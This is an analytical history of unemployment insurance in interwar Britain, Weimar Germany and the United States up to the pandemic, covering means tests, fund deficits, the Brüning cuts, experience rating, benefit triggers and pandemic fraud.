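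In July a committee under Sir George May of the Prudential insurance company forecast a budget deficit of £120 million and recommended cutting benefits by a fifth. Sloman's *Crisis, Coalition and Cuts* (2011) points out that the deficit was only 3.1% of GDP. The forecast also included £40 million of borrowing by the unemployment fund, which governments did not normally count in the budget. But a banking crisis was spreading from Austria and Germany, and investors were losing confidence in the pound. The Bank of England wanted measures that would reassure them, and the Conservative and Liberal leaders insisted on a benefit cut.

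The Labour Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed cutting benefits by 10%. His Cabinet would not agree, and on 24 August he formed a National Government with the Conservatives and Liberals, which almost all his former Labour colleagues opposed. The new government cut benefits by 10%, raised contributions, and reduced the pay of teachers, police and other public servants. Despite these measures, the pound left the gold standard in September.

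Falling prices softened the benefit cut for people who still qualified, but the bigger change was that fewer people did. The government limited insurance benefit to 26 weeks in a year and restored a stricter contribution test, which together excluded about 800,000 people. It abolished transitional benefit and offered those excluded means-tested "transitional payments" instead.

### The household means test

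The Treasury funded transitional payments, but the local authorities that ran poor relief decided how much each person needed. They looked at the income of the whole household. If a daughter found work, her unemployed father could lose part of his payment even though he had contributed to the fund for years. Claimants were treated much as applicants had been under the Poor Law, and many found the inquiry humiliating.

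Transitional payments cost £46.9 million in the year to October 1932. The minister estimated in Hansard (1933) that abolishing the means test would add £15 million a year, so the test was cutting the cost by roughly a quarter. The amounts people received depended heavily on where they lived, and neighbouring districts could be among the most and least generous in the country. Merriam and Bochner note that some authorities deliberately evaded the national rules.

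The fund recovered quickly. It stopped borrowing in March 1932, when it reached the £115 million limit, and by November 1933 it had repaid £2.7 million, although unemployment was still close to 20%. It could balance its books because it no longer had to support the long-term unemployed. By October 1933 the Treasury had spent £141 million on transitional benefit and transitional payments, more than the fund's debt.

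The Unemployment Act of 1934 made the division permanent. Insurance would pay benefits for 26 weeks, and for up to 20 more for people with long records of steady work. After that, a new national Unemployment Assistance Board would pay means-tested allowances on a uniform scale, in place of the local authorities.

When the Board introduced its scale in January 1935, payments fell for many families in areas where local authorities had been generous. Huge protests followed, especially in South Wales. In February the government suspended the cuts and let claimants keep whichever payment was higher, the old or the new. A revised scale began to take effect only in late 1936. The means test had survived strong opposition three years before the 1935 scale, but a single national scale made one minister answerable for every reduction in the country on the same day.

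### What the fund did for poor districts

Luzardo-Luna and Paker have estimated how far the scheme spread the losses of the Depression. They used 1,539 wage changes published by the Ministry of Labour between 1928 and 1932 to estimate men's wages by industry and county in England and Wales, then combined these estimates with unemployment rates. If a group earns an average wage w, has an unemployment rate u and can draw a benefit B, its expected earnings are w(1 − u) + Bu, compared with w(1 − u) without insurance.

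Suppose men in two counties earn 56 shillings a week when employed, and unemployment is 10% in one county and 30% in the other. Without insurance, their expected weekly incomes are 50.4 and 39.2 shillings. With a weekly benefit of 17 shillings, the rate for a single man after 1927, these rise to 52.1 and 44.3, and the gap falls from 11.2 shillings to 7.8. Because the benefit was flat, it also replaced a larger share of low wages than of high ones.

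Luzardo-Luna and Paker measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every group earns the same. Without the insurance, inequality in expected earnings over the five years would have been 9.0% higher across industries and 32.2% higher across counties. The insurance therefore reduced inequality by about 8% across industries and 24% across counties, though they report the reductions as 9% and 32%. Durham and South Wales gained most, and London gained little.

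The calculation assumes that wages and unemployment would have been the same without the scheme, and that the unemployed would have received nothing. Some would have had poor relief, so it probably overstates the benefit. The calculation also leaves out women, and inequality between counties was already small. Luzardo-Luna and Paker's results on family poverty are less reliable, because they apply the poverty line for a couple with three children to a couple with two. But the geographical result is convincing, and it follows from the scheme's design. In 1931 unemployment was 32.4% in Wales and 12.2% in London, so a national fund moved money from London to Wales without anyone having to vote for aid to Wales.

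### Whether the benefits caused unemployment

Some economists think the scheme created much of the unemployment it paid for. The French economist Jacques Rueff argued in *The Times* in June 1931 that wages had stopped falling in 1923 because workers could live on benefit instead of accepting lower pay. Bondfield replied that if insurance had kept wages from falling to starvation level, this was one of the greatest tributes it had ever received.

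The modern argument that insurance raised unemployment comes from Benjamin and Kochin's *Searching for an Explanation of Unemployment in Interwar Britain* (1979). Unemployment averaged 14% between 1921 and 1938 and never fell below 9.5%. They estimate that insurance added five to eight percentage points, because benefits were high relative to wages and had few conditions attached. For a family of four, benefits rose from 15% of the average man's wage in 1920 to 50% in 1928.

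The largest swings in unemployment don't follow the ratio of benefits to wages. Unemployment jumped from 3.9% in 1920 to 17.0% in 1921, when benefits were still only 24% of the wage. Between 1932 and 1937 unemployment halved, although benefits rose from 50% to 56% of the wage. Benjamin and Kochin allow for changes in output, so their claim about the average level of unemployment could still be right. But changes in demand for British goods must have caused most of the swings.

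Records of individual workers offer a better test, because people with different wages and families had different replacement rates at the same time. An earlier article also called *Unemployment in Interwar Britain* (Eichengreen 1987) examined about 2,400 men in 1929–31. Those with higher replacement rates were slightly more likely to be unemployed, but the effect was largely confined to men who were not their household's main earner. *Unemployment Incidence in Interwar London* (Hatton and Bailey 2002) used the records of 30,000 London workers and found no significant effect among adult men after allowing for skill and industry.

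Findings from London may not apply to Durham, however, and comparing individual workers would miss any effect that benefits had on everyone's wages, which was Rueff's point. Ohanian and Cole (2001), in *The Great U.K. Depression*, still count generous benefits and shocks to particular industries among the main causes of Britain's weak economy. By contrast, *Interwar U.K. unemployment* reworks Benjamin and Kochin's statistics and finds that the evidence counts against their argument once income tax rates and the war years are included.

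Employers adapted to the scheme. A firm with work for five drivers could keep six and lay each off in turn for three days, during which he drew benefit. According to Whiteside, a million of the three million claims in June 1921 came from people on short time. The practice spread the available work and also let firms pass part of their wage bill to the insurance fund. Large farmers had used poor relief in a similar way to keep labourers through the winter.

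But short-time working has little to do with the miners and shipbuilders who were out of work for years. People out of work for more than a year made up under 5% of the unemployed in 1929 and 22% between 1933 and 1937. They were mainly older men, and Eichengreen concludes that insurance had little to do with their unemployment. Benefits probably raised the unemployment rate somewhat, mostly through short spells out of work, but an estimate of five to eight percentage points looks too high.

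### Beveridge and the return to contributions

William Beveridge, who had helped design the 1911 scheme, based his plan for post-war Britain on the same principle. His 1942 report, *Social Insurance and Allied Services*, proposed flat benefits in return for flat contributions, with benefits high enough to live on and paid without a means test. He wrote that the British people wanted "benefit in return for contributions, rather than free allowances from the State", and cited their dislike of the means test as evidence.

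People still trusted contributions even though the fund had failed to pay its way for most of the inter-war years, because insolvency had harmed contributors less than the means test had. The Treasury lent the fund what it needed, and everyone with a sufficient contribution record received benefits. The people who suffered most in 1931 were those whom the new rules moved from insurance to assistance, and their treatment showed everyone else what a contribution record was worth. Many workers had reason to care. The unemployment rate in 1932 was 22%, but people moved in and out of work so often that 53% of workers were unemployed at some point in the year.

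Contributions also suited governments because they raised money with less public resentment than a tax and gave ministers a reason to refuse claims without inquiring into claimants' households. Germany's fund, founded in 1927, had much less credit to draw on during the same slump.

Parliament adopted most of Beveridge's plan in 1946 but rejected his proposal to pay unemployment benefit for as long as a person was out of work. Most claimants could draw it for 30 weeks, after which they had to apply for means-tested assistance. For the next two decades unemployment rarely rose above 3%, so few people reached the limit, and prolonged job losses did not strain the fund again until the 1970s.

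## Germany's unemployment insurance, 1927–1933

Germany had compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents and old age by the early 1890s, but it did not insure workers against unemployment until 1927. The new fund used up its reserve in just over a year. A dispute about its contribution rate then helped bring down the Weimar Republic's last government with a parliamentary majority. By 1932–33 the fund had a large surplus, although unemployment was close to its peak.

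### From relief to insurance

In November 1918 the government ordered municipalities to support people whom the war had left unemployed and in need. Taxes paid for this relief until 1923, when the government began to collect contributions from wages as well. Workers now contributed as they would to an insurance scheme, but they still had to pass a means test to receive relief, as Adamy and Steffen point out in *„Arbeitsmarktpolitik“ in der Depression* (1982). In 1926, 83% of the men on relief received less than half their last wage.

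Parliament ended this mismatch in July 1927, with about four-fifths of the votes in favour. The new scheme covered about 17 million manual and office workers. Anyone who lost a job involuntarily had a right to benefit for up to 26 weeks if they had done at least 26 weeks of insured work in the past year. There was no means test. The benefit ranged from 75% of the old wage in the lowest of eleven wage classes to 35% in the highest, plus 5% for each dependant.

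The contribution was 3% of wages, split equally between workers and employers, according to *Unemployment Insurance in Germany* (Barber, 1934), a report for the committee planning the American scheme. This was expected to bring in 52.5 million Reichsmarks a month, enough to support 700,000 claimants, or about 4% of the fund's members, at an expected cost of 75 marks each. A reserve was supposed to pay for another 600,000 for three months. The planners were confident enough to allow contributions as low as 1% once the reserve was full.

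The national government had covered the old scheme's deficits with grants. It now offered the fund only loans, because officials wanted workers and employers to remain responsible for their own scheme.

People who exhausted their insurance benefit could apply for crisis relief, which was means-tested and at first open only to certain occupations. The national government paid four-fifths of the cost and municipalities paid the rest. Anyone who did not qualify had to ask for municipal welfare.

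### The first deficits

Unemployment fell below 900,000 soon after the law was passed, but it exceeded 3 million in the harsh winter of 1928–29. The fund had spent its entire reserve of 105 million marks by the end of 1928, according to an article by the welfare reformer Helene Simon, translated by German History in Documents and Images. It started borrowing from the government in January 1929, and by March 1930 its deficit had reached 426 million marks.

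Parliament first tried to save money by restricting benefits for seasonal workers. From December 1928 they could draw insurance benefit for only six weeks of their usual off-season, and then had to pass a means test for further support. The rule applied to nearly a million people that winter, and between 60,000 and 100,000 of them failed the test.

In 1929 the employers' federation proposed a means test for all claimants and complained that many were abusing the scheme. Parliament tightened the rules in October, but Adamy and Steffen report that the measures against abuse saved only about 20 million marks, less than 2% of the fund's annual spending. The largest saving came from cutting the health insurance contributions the fund paid for claimants, which moved the cost to the health insurers.

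### Half a percentage point

The government at the time was a coalition led by the Social Democrat Hermann Müller. It ranged from his party, which had close ties to the trade unions, to the German People's Party, which represented business. The Social Democrats wanted to raise contributions, while the People's Party wanted to cut benefits. They agreed to raise contributions temporarily to 3.5% from January 1930, and in March the cabinet proposed to allow 4%.

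The extra half-point would not have covered the fund's deficit. The fund estimated that an average of 1.5 million claimants in 1930 would cost 1,550 million marks. A 3.5% contribution would bring in 1,015 million, and the extra half-point would have added 145 million, little more than a quarter of the shortfall. The actual average that year was almost 1.8 million claimants.

Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party suggested a compromise. The fund would look for savings first, and the government would decide later whether the fund still needed higher contributions. The People's Party, Müller and two of his Social Democratic ministers accepted, but the labour minister, Rudolf Wissell, refused. On 27 March the Social Democrats in parliament, more than a third of whom were leading trade unionists, rejected the compromise almost unanimously.

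The unions expected the delay to end in benefit cuts, which they thought they would be less able to resist by then. *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der grossen Koalition im März 1930* (Timm, 1952) supports this with strike figures. The share of strikes that failed rose from under 4% in 1928 to 66% in 1930. The ministers who favoured the compromise warned that the next government would depend on the strongest opponents of social insurance.

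That evening the finance minister, a member of the People's Party, said he would resign unless the cabinet presented Brüning's version to parliament. Müller saw no way out, and the whole cabinet resigned.

The insurance dispute was more the trigger for the break than its underlying cause. Timm argues that a shared interest in settling Germany's war reparations had held the coalition together. Parliament had approved that settlement earlier in March, and the parties then had to decide who would pay for the reparations and the slump. Brüning formed a new government within three days. German History in Documents and Images' *The Brüning Cabinet (March 30, 1930)* takes this speed as a sign that opponents of parliamentary government had been preparing for some time.

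Still, the fund's design made such a dispute likely. The government lent the fund money with no agreed way to repay it if unemployment stayed high, so each shortfall reopened the question of whether to raise contributions or cut benefits.

### The cuts under Brüning and Papen

Brüning had no majority in parliament and relied increasingly on emergency decrees, which the president could issue under the constitution. He raised contributions by far more than the Social Democrats had asked for and cut benefits. His successor, Franz von Papen, cut benefits further.

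| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| August 1930 | Contribution rises from 3.5% to 4.5% of wages |
| October 1930 | Contribution rises to 6.5% |
| April 1931 | National government stops supporting the fund |
| June 1931 | Benefits fall by 5% of the old wage; married women must prove need; people under 21 get nothing if their family has a legal duty to support them |
| October 1931 | Maximum duration falls from 26 weeks to 20 |
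| June 1932 | Benefits fall by about another quarter; means test after six weeks |

The decision to stop supporting the fund made most of the later cuts unavoidable. Brüning also capped the contribution at 6.5%, so the fund could balance its books only by paying out less. Meanwhile, the number of contributors fell from 15.4 million in 1929 to 11.5 million in 1931, and wages fell too. Britain's fund, by contrast, kept borrowing until March 1932.

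The average benefit fell from 81 marks a month in 1927 to 43 in the winter of 1932–33, a cut of 46%. Prices fell by more than a fifth over roughly the same period, so the loss of purchasing power was closer to 30%.

From June 1932, claimants had a right to benefit for only six weeks. After that, local welfare officials used municipal welfare standards to decide whether they were in need. Workers were paying insurance contributions but receiving assistance based on need, as they had before 1927, and the contribution was now more than twice as high.

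### A surplus in the worst of the depression

Registered unemployment peaked at 6.1 million in February 1932 and averaged 5.6 million over the year. According to an estimate from the time, about 2 million others, many of them women and young people, had dropped out of the labour market without registering.

In 1930–31 public money covered a deficit of more than 600 million marks in the unemployment insurance fund. The fund then ran surpluses of 24 million marks in 1931–32 and 373 million in 1932–33. In 1932–33 its contribution income fell by 22%, to about 1 billion marks, but its spending on benefits fell by 56%.

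The fund could do this because it supported so few of the unemployed. Adamy and Steffen write that fewer than two-fifths of them were entitled to insurance benefit in 1932. Official counts of recipients suggest the true figure was about a fifth, or 1.1 million people. About 1.4 million received crisis relief and 2 million received municipal welfare. That leaves roughly a million registered unemployed people who received none of the three.

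Most of the surplus went to other unemployed people. The government used 253 million marks of it for crisis relief and 53 million for municipal welfare, which taxes had previously financed. Adamy and Steffen calculate that the 1932–33 surplus could have paid the reduced insurance benefit to about 750,000 more people. Instead, the government used workers' and employers' contributions to relieve its own budget, and its share of all spending on the unemployed fell from 38% in 1929–30 to 28% in 1932–33.

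Municipalities had to take over much of the support for the unemployed. Their welfare spending on the unemployed rose from about 180 million marks in 1929–30 to 1.4 billion in 1932–33, roughly three times what the insurance fund paid in benefits. The national government covered about half of this cost, but some municipalities, mostly rural, had stopped paying welfare. In October 1932, 59 of every 1,000 people in Berlin were unemployed and on municipal welfare, compared with 11 in Württemberg, a state in the south-west. As under the English Poor Law, the places that lost the most work had to support the most people.

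Adamy and Steffen blame the government for withdrawing from the scheme. They are right that the government chose to make the unemployed and the municipalities bear so much of the cost, but contributions alone could not have preserved the benefits of 1927. Paying all 5.6 million registered unemployed the average 1927 benefit, reduced in line with prices, would have cost about 4.2 billion marks a year. Funding this from contributions alone would have required a rate of about 27% of wages. Any shortfall could only have been covered by taxes or borrowing, and German governments could no longer borrow abroad. Historians still disagree about whether Brüning had a realistic alternative.

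### Austerity and the Nazi vote

The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932. Its leaders campaigned against Brüning's cuts. Hitler wrote in a pamphlet that Brüning's decree of December 1931 would "help my party to victory". In another pamphlet, the party promised to preserve social insurance.

*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2017) tests whether the Nazis gained more votes where spending cuts and tax increases were larger. It uses results from about 100 cities and 1,000 districts in the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. For the cities, it compares changes in the Nazi vote with changes in total municipal spending, allowing for unemployment and a measure of local economic activity.

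When a city's spending was one standard deviation lower, its Nazi vote was 0.42 standard deviations higher. That is about 3.6 percentage points, judging by how much the vote varied between cities in July 1932, when the party averaged 33.5% in these cities. The link was strongest for spending on health and welfare. The party also won more votes in cities where death rates rose more.

A city might have cut spending because its economy was collapsing, and the collapse itself could have won votes for the Nazis. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore looked at how much each city had depended on money from the national government in 1929. National cuts would hit more dependent cities harder, whatever happened to their own economies later. This method gave a somewhat larger but much less precise estimate of the effect.

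They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies and politics but state governments with different budgets. The sample contained 459 border districts, which formed 1,080 pairs because many had several neighbours across the border. They measured austerity as a rise in a state's income or wage tax revenue relative to state and municipal spending. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations higher, or about 3 to 4 percentage points.

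These comparisons make it likely that austerity won the Nazis some votes, but some results are weaker than others. In the strictest version of the border comparison, the effect is no longer statistically significant when austerity is measured by income taxes. Across all districts, higher wage taxes were almost unrelated to the Nazi vote in 1930 and 1932. A clear link appears only when March 1933 is compared with 1930, and the 1933 election took place amid Nazi violence and intimidation.

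The study provides even less evidence about unemployment insurance. It measures total spending and taxes, whereas the benefit cuts were national. When people lost their insurance benefit and turned to municipal welfare, their city had to spend more, so a city with many such people could appear in the data to have had less austerity.

Unemployed workers were also more likely to turn to the Communists than to the Nazis. In these results, austerity mattered more in rural districts and districts with many self-employed people and civil servants. If benefit cuts helped the Nazis, they may have done so by frightening people who still had work, but the study does not test this.

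The timing doesn't fit a simple link between benefit cuts and Nazi votes either. Papen cut benefits deeply in June 1932, and the cuts were still in force in November, when the Nazi vote fell from 37% to 33%. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues associate that fall with the tax credits and public works that Papen had begun to introduce.

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. His government removed farm workers and female domestic servants from the scheme, and from October it made the insurance fund pay the whole cost of crisis relief. When Barber wrote her report in November 1934, the contribution was still 6.5%, and claimants still had to prove need after six weeks.

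## American unemployment insurance from 1935 to the pandemic

The United States created unemployment insurance in August 1935 as part of the Social Security Act. According to a history quoted in *Back to the base-ics* (Raderman, 2026), the designers knew how heavily Britain's fund had borrowed and were "extremely cautious" about balancing benefits against contributions. The scheme has lasted more than 90 years but now reaches fewer than a third of the unemployed.

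### The bargain of 1935

Before 1935 only Wisconsin had an unemployment insurance law. A state that taxed its employers to pay for benefits risked losing business to states that didn't. The Social Security Act dealt with this by taxing employers everywhere, at 3% of payroll from 1938, and letting them subtract most of the tax if they paid into an approved state scheme. A state without a scheme would save its employers nothing, because they would owe the money to Washington instead, and soon every state had a scheme.

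The tax works in a similar way today. The federal government charges employers 6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, but gives back 5.4 points if the state follows federal rules. An employer therefore normally pays 0.6%, or $42 a year for each worker. States also collect their own taxes and keep the money in separate trust funds at the US Treasury. Only Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania tax workers as well as employers.

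The states decide most of what matters to claimants. The federal government "sets broad guidelines", in the words of the Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026), and pays part of the administrative costs. It does not require states to hold a particular level of reserves, replace a particular share of wages, or pay benefits for 26 weeks.

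### Experience rating

Wisconsin charged employers more if more of their former workers drew benefits. This practice, called experience rating, was based partly on insurance against workplace injuries. The Niskanen Center's *Creating a more dynamic unemployment insurance system* reports that most other states copied it. As of 1998, no other country's public unemployment insurance had it (Baicker, Goldin and Katz, *A Distinctive System*).

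Many states keep an account for each employer. They add up the taxes the employer has paid, subtract the benefits its former workers have drawn, and divide the balance by its taxable payroll. Employers with lower results pay higher tax rates. A firm with 100 workers in a state that taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's pay has a taxable payroll of $1 million. If a former worker draws $500 a week for 16 weeks, the state subtracts $8,000 from the firm's account. If a few such claims raise the firm's tax rate from 2% to 3%, it pays another $10,000 a year until its record improves.

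Experience rating makes it more expensive for employers to pass their wage bill to the fund, as British firms did with short-time working. Research cited in Cramer and Nunn's *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (2026) suggests that it reduces layoffs. But it also gives employers a reason to dispute their former workers' claims. Another study cited by Cramer and Nunn found that employers whose taxes rise more steeply with claims contest those claims more often. Raderman adds that employers may avoid hiring people with patchy work records, and that employers' tax rates go up after a recession, just as they are trying to recover.

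The penalty also has a ceiling, so when a firm already paying the top rate lays off another worker, it owes nothing more and steadier employers cover the cost. Baicker and colleagues found that states with more seasonal factories in 1909–29 paid higher benefits in 1947–69, at least where manufacturing was a fairly small part of the economy. They suggest that seasonal industries lobbied for the higher benefits.

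Experience rating does nothing to discourage the kind of job loss that AI seems to be causing so far. A firm that stops hiring beginners pays no extra tax, because people it never hired can't claim benefits.

### Why states keep taxes and benefits low

The federal credit was supposed to stop states from competing through low taxes, but experience rating allowed that competition to resume. An employer with a good record gets the full 5.4-point credit even if its state charges it much less. In January 2026, twelve states had a minimum tax rate of zero, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

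The share of wages that states tax has also shrunk. In 1940 employers paid the federal tax on the first $3,000 of each worker's pay, which covered more than 90% of wages in the scheme. Congress has raised this limit, called the taxable wage base, only three times since, and has left it at $7,000 since 1983. States may set a higher base. As of January 2026, Washington's was $78,200, while Arkansas, California, Florida, Louisiana and Tennessee used the federal minimum. Raderman calculates that the 22 states that index their base to wages tax about half of all wages, while the others tax about a fifth.

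A low wage base raises little money and falls most heavily on employers of low-paid workers. California taxes only the first $7,000 of a worker's annual wages, which is a third of a café worker's $21,000 wage but about 5% of a software worker's $130,000 salary. At the state's top rate of 6.2%, an employer pays at most $434 a year per worker. Someone who draws California's maximum benefit for 26 weeks receives $11,700, equal to about 27 years of those payments.

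When a recession empties its trust fund, a state can borrow from the federal government. If it hasn't repaid the loan after about two years, its employers' federal tax credit starts to shrink by 0.3 percentage points each year. The state must then raise taxes, which employers resist, or cut benefits, which mostly affects people who still have jobs and don't expect to lose them. Nine states cut their maximum weeks of benefits after the recession of 2007–09. Officials in five of them told government auditors that rebuilding the trust fund was a key reason.

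States also cut taxes when their funds are healthy. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Iowa reduced its wage base from $39,500 to $20,400 and its top rate from 7% to 5.4%, under a law that Iowa Workforce Development (2026) describes as simplifying the tax. Iowa pays benefits for at most 16 weeks. New York instead raised both its wage base and its maximum benefit, as a comparison with the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2025) shows.

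Most states lack the unemployment insurance reserves recommended for a recession. The Department of Labor recommends that each state hold enough to pay a year of benefits at the average cost of its three most expensive years in the past twenty. In January 2026, 18 of the 53 state and territorial funds had that much, down from 31 in early 2020, according to the department's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026). California had $20 million in its fund and owed the federal government $21.4 billion. Because of the unpaid loan, its employers paid a federal unemployment tax rate of 1.8% for 2025, three times the normal rate.

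### What an office worker would get

At least 16 states pay unemployment benefits for a maximum of fewer than 26 weeks, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*. Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee currently pay for no more than 12. The maximum weekly benefit ranges from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington. In the year to July 2026, the average payment was $492 a week for about 16 weeks, and 36% of recipients exhausted their benefits, the U.S. Department of Labor reports.

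Suppose an office worker with no dependants who earns $130,000 a year, or $2,500 a week, loses their job. The table uses the benefit caps of January 2026.

| State | Maximum weekly benefit | Share of old wage replaced | Maximum weeks | Most the worker could draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 11% | 12 | $3,300 |
| California | $450 | 18% | 26 | $11,700 |
| Texas | $605 | 24% | 26 | $15,730 |
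| New York | $869 | 35% | 26 | $22,594 |
| Washington | $1,152 | 46% | 26 | $29,952 |

In Florida the worker would get the same $275 a week as someone who had earned $28,600 a year. Even in Washington, the benefit would replace less than half the worker's wage.

### Who gets nothing

Self-employed people, including contractors and people who find work through apps, get nothing from regular unemployment insurance because no employer pays into the fund for them. New graduates looking for their first job get nothing either. States also usually turn away people who quit without a good reason, were fired for misconduct or refused suitable work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation*.

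People with short or sparse work records often fail the earnings test. States normally count wages from the first four of the last five completed quarters. For someone who starts a first job in January and loses it in May, that period is the previous calendar year, so none of their earnings count. Most states will then check the latest four completed quarters, but many require wages in at least two of them, and this worker has wages in only one. In 2023 the earnings needed to qualify ranged from $130 in Hawaii to $8,103 in Arizona.

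In 2024 about 9% of unemployed people in Kentucky drew benefits, compared with nearly 59% in Minnesota, according to *Boosting Economic Resilience* (2025). The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which published the report and campaigns for wider coverage, calculates that another 2.4 million people would have received benefits that year if every state had matched Minnesota.

Cramer and Nunn estimate that 46% of the unemployed were eligible for benefits in 2024, about five points fewer than in 2000. If states had kept their maximum weeks of benefits at 2000 levels, the figure would have been 2.6 points higher. A change in who is unemployed, mainly a rise in long-term unemployment, accounts for about two points of the decline. The estimate leaves out the earnings test, so the true share is probably lower than 46%.

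The recipiency rate fell by more than nine points over the same period, so falling eligibility can't be the whole explanation. Some people expect to find work soon and don't bother to claim. Others don't know how to, or dislike the paperwork. A researcher who contacted all 50 state agencies waited less than ten minutes for help in some and couldn't reach a person at all in others.

In some states the number of claimants doesn't rise with unemployment. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, while the number of people drawing benefits fell by nearly 13%, according to NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026). In Arkansas and Arizona the number fell by more than 20%, although unemployment rose by at least half a percentage point.

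This makes the scheme cheap. State benefits cost about 0.4% of covered wages in 2025, judging by Department of Labor figures. Paying half the average wage to every unemployed person would have cost about 2.2% by the break-even formula.

### Extended Benefits and their late triggers

In 1970 Congress created Extended Benefits, a permanent programme for people who exhaust their regular benefits when unemployment is high. It usually adds 13 weeks, or half the state's normal maximum if that is shorter, so a claimant in Florida would get only six. States can add more weeks when unemployment is very high. The federal government and the states normally split the cost.

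Under the basic rule, the payments start automatically when the insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. This rate is the number of people drawing regular state benefits as a share of the jobs that the scheme covers. It leaves out unemployed people who never qualified and those who have exhausted their benefits.

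The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* assumes an insured rate of 1.3% for fiscal 2026, with total unemployment at 4.0%. At that ratio, total unemployment would have to reach about 15% before the insured rate reached 5%. An ordinary recession would activate the trigger at a lower total unemployment rate, because a wave of layoffs produces many new claimants. But if unemployment rose because firms had stopped hiring, the trigger might never activate.

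The extra weeks of benefits also depend on how unemployment compares with earlier years. If unemployment stays high for three years, it is no longer well above its recent level, and the extra weeks can stop while jobs are still scarce. States may adopt another trigger based on total unemployment, which starts at 6.5%, but many have been reluctant because they would have to pay half the cost.

Congress has repeatedly passed temporary extensions of unemployment benefits, starting in 1958. The one that began in July 2008 lasted until December 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. With it and Extended Benefits, some people could receive up to 99 weeks of support. Temporary extensions can provide far more help than the permanent rules, but they start only after Congress agrees on them and can lapse whenever it disagrees. In November 2026, Extended Benefits were not available in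 any state.

### The pandemic expansion

In March 2020 new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record. That month Congress passed the CARES Act, which made three large additions to the state schemes. It added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit until the end of July. It created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for self-employed people and others who could not get regular benefits. It also paid for extra weeks of benefits after regular benefits ran out.

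Congress meant the $600 to raise benefits to roughly the average lost wage. It chose a flat sum largely because many states' computers could not calculate a separate top-up for each person. A worker who had earned $600 a week and qualified for half of that in regular benefits now received $900, or 150% of the old wage. The office worker in California would have received $1,050, or 42%. Ganong, Noel and Vavra calculated in 2020 that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work.

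The table gives U.S. Department of Labor figures for what the main programmes cost in the two fiscal years from October 2019 to September 2021.

| Programme | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Weekly supplement ($600, later $300) | 438 |
| Regular state benefits | 187 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | 130 |
| Extra weeks | 90 |

In all, 53 million people received about $850 billion in benefits during the pandemic, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a policy brief for NELP (Evermore 2026). That is about $16,000 each. Over the same two years, states collected only $87 billion for their funds, less than half the cost of regular benefits. Their federal loans peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021. Employers' contributions therefore covered only a small part of the response, and the federal government borrowed most of the rest.

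Evermore credits the programmes with saving lives and making the recession short. They helped people keep spending, though other federal aid and the reopening of businesses also contributed to the recovery. Ganong, Greig and colleagues later found from bank records that the supplements had a large effect on spending but a small effect on how quickly people found jobs. The effect on job-finding may differ in other slumps, because in 2020 many employers were closed and many unemployed people expected to return to their old jobs.

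### Crashed computers and fraud

State agencies were not equipped to pay out the money. They made 5.1 million first payments of regular benefits in fiscal 2019 and 29.7 million in fiscal 2020. Spending on administration rose much less, from $4.0 billion to $5.9 billion. Even in normal times, federal grants for administration have not kept up with costs. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) expects its grant for 2026 to be $0.9 million less than in 2004, before adjusting for inflation.

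In April 2020 nearly every state's computer system crashed, and many people waited weeks for their first payment. By May, organised criminals were filing false claims in large numbers. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was especially easy to defraud because applicants at first certified their own eligibility, and there was often no employer to contradict them. Some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud, which delayed genuine claims.

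The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid, was lost to fraud. The estimate is an extrapolation, because investigators have confirmed only a small part of that fraud. Even the lower figure is more than the country normally spends on unemployment benefits in two years.

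Honest claimants also got into trouble. Several states asked PUA applicants only once whether they had lost work because of the pandemic. In the autumn the Department of Labor told these states they needed an answer for every week, so they had to go back and ask everyone they had paid. People who did not reply, including some who never received the question, could be told to repay money they had been entitled to.

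Congress made the work harder by repeatedly acting at the last minute. The $600 supplement expired in July 2020 with no replacement. President Trump then announced a temporary $400 supplement. The states were supposed to pay a quarter of it but had no money for this, so his administration let them count their existing benefits instead. By the time the funding ran out on 5 September, fewer than half the states were paying the supplement. Trump signed an extension of the other programmes, with a $300 supplement, only days before they were due to end in December. Payments still stopped for a while in some states because staff had to reprogram their systems.

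Congress gave the states an extra $1 billion for administration in March 2020, but even with more money they could not have replaced decades-old systems and trained new staff in a few weeks. Dube (2021), in *A plan to reform the unemployment insurance system in the United States*, judged that the scheme had delivered important relief but that states lacked the administrative capacity to run it well.

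### Half the states withdraw

In March 2021 Congress extended the programmes until September, but states took part through voluntary agreements and could withdraw. Montana announced on 4 May that it would withdraw. Its decision and a weak jobs report a few days later encouraged other Republican-led states to follow. They argued that the benefits were keeping people from working. Eventually 26 states announced that they would leave some or all of the programmes early (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2022, *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits*). Most of the withdrawals took effect between 12 June and 10 July. Courts in Indiana and Maryland ordered those states to keep paying.

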